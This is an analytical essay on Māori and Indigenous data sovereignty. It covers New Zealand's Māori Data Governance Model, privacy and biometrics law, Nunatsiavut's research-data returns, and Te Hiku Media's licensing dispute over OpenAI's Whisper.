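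The moa case shows how far Indigenous data sovereignty extends beyond privacy, since the bird's DNA cannot identify any living person. It is less useful as evidence of harm, because Kukutai and Black do not describe any damage from the open copy. The wrong, if there was one, was that Māori lost their say. Kukutai and Black also call the bone "poorly provenanced", so it is unclear which tribe should have had that say.

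Tighter control would reduce the benefits of open data. With open data, other scientists can check a result straight away, and a student without funding can use the same sequence as a large laboratory. If permission takes months, some researchers will use other data instead, and Indigenous peoples may miss out on the research. In their 2021 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider leaving Indigenous data unused as regrettable as misusing it.

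Kukutai and Black reply that the benefits of open science are unequally distributed, and that controlled sharing already works. The tribe Rangitāne o Manawatū authorises access to genome sequences from mānuka, a flowering plant, collected on its lands. For the kākāpō, an endangered parrot, the government's conservation agency manages access with the Ngāi Tahu tribe. These examples show that data can be shared without being fully open. But Kukutai and Black don't report how many requests the guardians approve or how long they take to answer, so it is hard to tell how much these arrangements hinder research.

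## Who controls the data in practice

Kukutai expected Indigenous communities to gain more from building their own tools than from regulators. New Zealand is a good place to test that forecast because it has both a detailed framework for public agencies and several working community projects.

### The Māori Data Governance Model

The framework is the Māori Data Governance Model. It came out of a 2019 agreement called Mana Ōrite ("equal authority") between Stats NZ, the national statistics office, and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which handles data matters for the national forum of iwi (tribes). Te Kāhui Raraunga, the charitable trust that does the group's practical work, led the design from 2020 with Māori experts and 16 government agencies, and published the Model in 2023. It has eight areas of action:

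- Workforce: agencies adopt anti-racist data practices and invest in Māori data expertise.
- Infrastructure: agencies support decentralised storage instead of relying on large central repositories.
- Collection: Māori information needs take priority, and free, prior and informed consent is a minimum.
- Protection: agencies provide for Māori authority over the data as well as privacy and security.
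- Access, sharing and repatriation: rules settle who can share what, and communities get a fair part of the benefit.
- Use and reuse: agencies seek both individual and collective consent, and Māori can question the algorithms that affect them.
- Quality: Māori define the standards for Māori data.
- Classification: agencies work out which data is Māori data, which of it matters to particular tribes, and which could do most harm if it leaked.

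The concrete directives under these headings include an end to storing Māori data offshore, the return of data to the groups it came from, and a Chief Māori Data Steward to oversee the work across government. Kukutai (2024) lists them in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance*, her paper for the UN expert seminar that December. The directive on offshore storage is a data localisation rule, so the Model uses data sovereignty in the narrow sense as one of several tools.

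Agencies are free to ignore the directives in Te Kāhui Raraunga's *Māori Data Governance Model*. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describes them as guidance and sees the Model's practical value partly in self-assessment. As an example, she cites an audit of the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The app met 7 of 24 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 9. The Model itself recognises that Māori could not exercise authority over their data without changes to the law and to leadership in government.

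Kukutai's 2023 article reported concerns that agencies would do little to change without legislation. That has largely proved right, as the uptake since then has mostly been in documents. The foreign ministry (MFAT) wrote its own *Maori Data Governance Strategy* in August 2024, and the New Zealand Government's guidance on generative AI, *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI*, lists the Model as recommended reading. Kukutai told the UN seminar that a growing number of agencies had put parts of the Model into their documents, without any meaningful shift of control to Māori. A 2026 workshop notice from ARANZ, the archives and records association, claims that no local council has implemented any Māori data governance framework, though the notice advertises a course on how to do so.

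In December 2025 Kukutai gave evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached Te Tiriti. In *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025) she called the Crown "reluctant" to put Māori data rights into practice, probably because doing so would challenge its power over the data. She saw "no valid reasons" for the Crown not to use the Model. But she wrote that the Model would need considerable money for infrastructure and staff, which seems at least a reason for delay. She also mentioned that Payments NZ, which governs the country's core payment systems, had adapted the Model for its own use although it had no obligation to do so.

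Events in March 2026 show how little influence the Model has when a decision is pressing. The United States had asked countries in its visa waiver programme to negotiate access to biometric data such as fingerprints and face images. 1News' *Fears for Māori DNA in border control requests for personal data* reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga urged the government to apply the Model to the talks. 1News also asked the foreign ministry how it was taking Māori data sovereignty into account. In the published reply, a spokesperson said that officials were clarifying the request and explaining New Zealand's legislative settings, but did not mention Māori data. The ministry had written a Māori data governance strategy 19 months earlier. There is no clear sign that the Model's status had changed by late 2026.

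The government has made one of the Model's minimum standards harder to meet. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop sending every household a census form, which lets people see what information they are giving, and would instead link records that agencies already hold, along with some surveys. Kukutai argues that free, prior and informed consent is "almost impossible to uphold" in such a system, because people generate data every time they deal with an agency and may not know how officials will reuse it.

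### What the law provides

At the UN seminar, Kukutai went through New Zealand's statutes and found little protection for collective rights. The Privacy Act 2020 has no clause on Te Tiriti, so a tribe that wants to stop someone disclosing its genealogies has few ways to use the Act. The only indirect one is a requirement that the Privacy Commissioner take account of "cultural perspectives on privacy". The Data and Statistics Act 2022, by contrast, recognises the Crown's responsibility to give effect to the principles of Te Tiriti. It also requires the Government Statistician to foster Māori capability to collect and use data, but does not address who owns the data.

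Kukutai recommended that states protect Indigenous data sovereignty through "bespoke laws, policies and frameworks". She still described communities as crucial, partly because the law had given them so little help. In her April 2024 commentary, she had similarly argued that without a Māori data sovereignty law or collective privacy rights, the "best line of defense" may be Māori communities themselves. Read alongside the 2023 article, these texts suggest that community action was a second-best option that was available sooner.

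The rules on biometrics gave regulators a chance to do better. In an April 2025 commentary, Kukutai argued that a changing geopolitical climate called for more protection of biometric data, and listed Māori concerns about racial profiling, misidentification and surveillance. The Privacy Commissioner was then preparing a code of practice, and Scoop quotes Kukutai as seeing "immense opportunity" in the Privacy Act's reference to culture. Two months later she was disappointed because, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand biometrics code faces Māori criticism over consent*, she thought the early proposals had looked strong but that free, prior and informed consent, limits on web scraping and cultural considerations had all been dropped under pressure from industry groups.

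She said this before the Commissioner published the final code, which took effect in November 2025. She was right about consent, which the code does not make a general condition of using biometrics, but she was too pessimistic about culture. Before using biometrics, an organisation must judge whether the use is proportionate, taking into account the cultural effects on Māori. But the organisation makes that judgement itself, so Māori have no authority over the decision.

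Kukutai thought First Nations in Canada were better placed because they had the UN Declaration Act and federal money for regional data centres under the First Nations Data Governance Strategy. The Act, passed in 2021, commits the government to bring federal law into line with the Declaration and carry out an action plan. New Zealand has no equivalent. The Canadian combination is stronger in principle because the centres give First Nations somewhere to keep and analyse data, and the Act gives them a legal commitment to cite when a ministry is slow to hand data over. Neither gives a First Nation direct control over data that a university already holds.

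### Promises without penalties

Even an Indigenous government with real legal authority may not receive the data that researchers agree to share. Nunatsiavut, an Inuit region in northern Labrador, gained self-government through a constitutionally protected treaty signed in 2005. Researchers who want to work there apply to a committee of the Nunatsiavut Government. *Good data relations key to Indigenous research sovereignty* (Ortenzi, Flowers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 369 projects that the committee approved between 2011 and 2021. In 203 of them, the researchers had said they would share their data, but only 66 projects returned any, about a third of the number that promised.

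Even that count is generous, because it includes projects that sent something only after the study team wrote to remind them. Most of the returns were one-page summaries, and the spreadsheets that did arrive often had no explanation of what the columns meant or how the data was collected. However, 29 projects told the team that they had not finished collecting data. Some researchers could not make a small sample anonymous, and others had already destroyed their data under policies they had declared in advance.

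Ortenzi and colleagues think most failures to share data were unintentional. Students had graduated, supervisors did not know where the files were, and many researchers wanted to publish first. Several researchers who had promised data showed less goodwill and now wanted the Nunatsiavut Government to explain its request.

Researchers who broke their promise to share data faced no consequences, because approval did not depend on sharing it. Those who reported signing a research agreement with the Nunatsiavut Government returned data more often, and often before publication. This fits the idea that obligations work better than principles, although researchers who signed agreements were probably already more committed. The team recommends that Indigenous research boards make the return of results a condition of future approval. That would put pressure on researchers who need approval again,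 but not on those who never applied. The team found ten published papers on the region that it could not match to any approved project.

Such a condition would also be hard to classify as either bottom-up action or top-down regulation, the two approaches Kukutai contrasts. It would be regulation backed by a penalty, but an Indigenous government would impose it. Her article does not discuss this third possibility, which may be the most promising for peoples who have their own governments.

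### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Kukutai's main example of community action is Te Hiku Media, which the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago to revive and promote the Māori language after the government had suppressed it for decades. Te Hiku built its speech-to-text engine to transcribe hundreds of hours of speech by elders and other community members. It later built other tools, including Rongo, an app that assesses a learner's pronunciation, and Papa Reo, an interface that lets other developers use its language technology.

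In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system whose languages include Māori. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio already paired with transcripts on the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text. Te Hiku's team replied in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They called it "ground-breaking" that one model could transcribe many languages, but asked where the Indigenous data had come from. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they also asked who gave the developers "the right to create a derived work from that data" and then release it openly.

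According to Te Hiku's post, Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori speech. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, gives the same figure, which has become the standard one. Radford and colleagues used software to detect the language of each recording. If the software labelled the speech as Māori and the transcript was in English, they used the pair to train Whisper to translate into English, and the 1,381 hours appear to be of this kind. Their paper acknowledges that most of the supposed Welsh in the translation data was English that the software had misidentified. Some of the "Māori" may be English too, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Māori speech OpenAI took, and the true amount could be well below it. Te Hiku's objection is about permission and would apply even if the amount were a tenth of the reported figure.

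Undoing Whisper's release would be difficult. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that OpenAI work with Māori on how it could use their data, then retrain Whisper without the Māori language. A reply pointed out that the version under discussion handled only English. Even if OpenAI retrained the multilingual versions, everyone who had downloaded the old ones would still have them.

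There is less public information about Te Hiku's accusation against Lionbridge. Te Hiku calls language data the last frontier of colonisation, but Kukutai does not describe what Lionbridge collected or give the company's side.

### What the stewardship licence can do

Te Hiku doesn't release its own tools openly, but uses what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, from a Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the Papa Reo interface must sign a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai's April 2024 commentary, signatories agree not to use it for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, to mine Māori data, or for anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The licence for Te Hiku's transcription tool bars users from building Māori language models with it.

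The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, from the radio station Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika (Te Hiku), leaves guardianship of the tools with the station and guardianship of each recording with whoever submitted it. That person or group decides whether Te Hiku can use the recording to improve its service. The licence also includes the argument that open access would mainly help companies that are already rich, because most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from freely available tools. This is a reasonable worry about speech technology, where a large company can add a free dataset to thousands of hours of its own. But a Māori student who wants to build a small language model also has to ask Te Hiku, and it is not obvious why one northern broadcaster should make that decision for a language spoken by all tribes.

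The licence's main weakness is that, as a contract, it binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose Te Hiku broadcasts an interview with an elder and a viewer uploads a captioned copy to a video site. A company that downloads the copy to train a speech model has never used Papa Reo or signed anything. The broadcast's copyright owner might have a claim, but the elder's tribe, as a tribe, would not. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, but this has not given Māori a collective right to stop a company from training on recordings of it. No wording in the licence could have stopped Whisper's developers, because they needed nothing from Te Hiku.

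In 2026 someone who wants to transcribe Māori automatically can use Te Hiku's tools on its terms, or download a general model such as Whisper without asking any Māori organisation. It is hard to say which works better, since a current public test of both on the same recordings is difficult to find. The difference matters because developers have a reason to accept Te Hiku's conditions as long as its engine is clearly better, but if general models catch up, developers who dislike the conditions can use those models instead.

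Other Māori projects have similarly gained control by owning the system that holds the data. The technology company Āhau built an app in which families record their genealogies. The app encrypts the information on their devices or a computer run by the kin group, and the company keeps no copy. Te Kāhui Raraunga is piloting a storage network for tribes. It also runs Te Whata, a platform that gave tribes Māori vaccination rates down to the neighbourhood block during the pandemic, so they knew where to send outreach teams.

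Te Whata gets most of its data from government agencies, so its success is only partly bottom-up. A newer project also relies on government help. In the 2023 census, hundreds of people wrote in Ngāti Apakura as their tribe, although it was not on the form's official list. Waatea News (2026) reported in March that the tribe was starting a two-year programme in which Stats NZ specialists would help it design its own surveys and data rules. Community action has produced more visible results than regulation since 2023, as Kukutai expected. But several of the best results depended on a government agency's cooperation, and New Zealand has hardly tried binding law.

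### Artificial intelligence since the article

Te Kāhui Raraunga extended the Model to AI in October 2025. Its framework, described in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), would have agencies monitor their systems for bias and be able to change or abandon any that prove prejudiced. It also recommends a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, an independent monitoring body and an overhaul of the public sector's Algorithm Charter. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the trust's lead technician, pointed out that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. The register and the monitoring body would be useful because a tribe may have no way to discover that an algorithm is using its data. Like the Model, the framework depends on the government choosing to adopt it.

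Māori who spoke publicly about AI in 2026 were worried about it, but many of them also wanted to build it. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. In November, the technologist Amber Craig said in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) that companies take Māori knowledge offshore and then "sell it back to our own people" as answers about their own genealogy and traditions. Her community at Papawai Marae is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it there.

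Others put more weight on taking part in AI. Tukaki's *Who Owns the Future?* (2026) reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, wants Indigenous communities to help shape AI and not merely consume it. Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI*, from August, describes a partnership with the Māori organisation Te Puna Ora o Mataatua to explore uses of AI in housing, health and family services, under Māori values. These individual views from Māori media cannot show what most Māori think. Craig and Walker would probably agree about who should control the data, but a community that follows Walker's advice will have to decide how much of its data to put into systems that mostly belong to other people for now.
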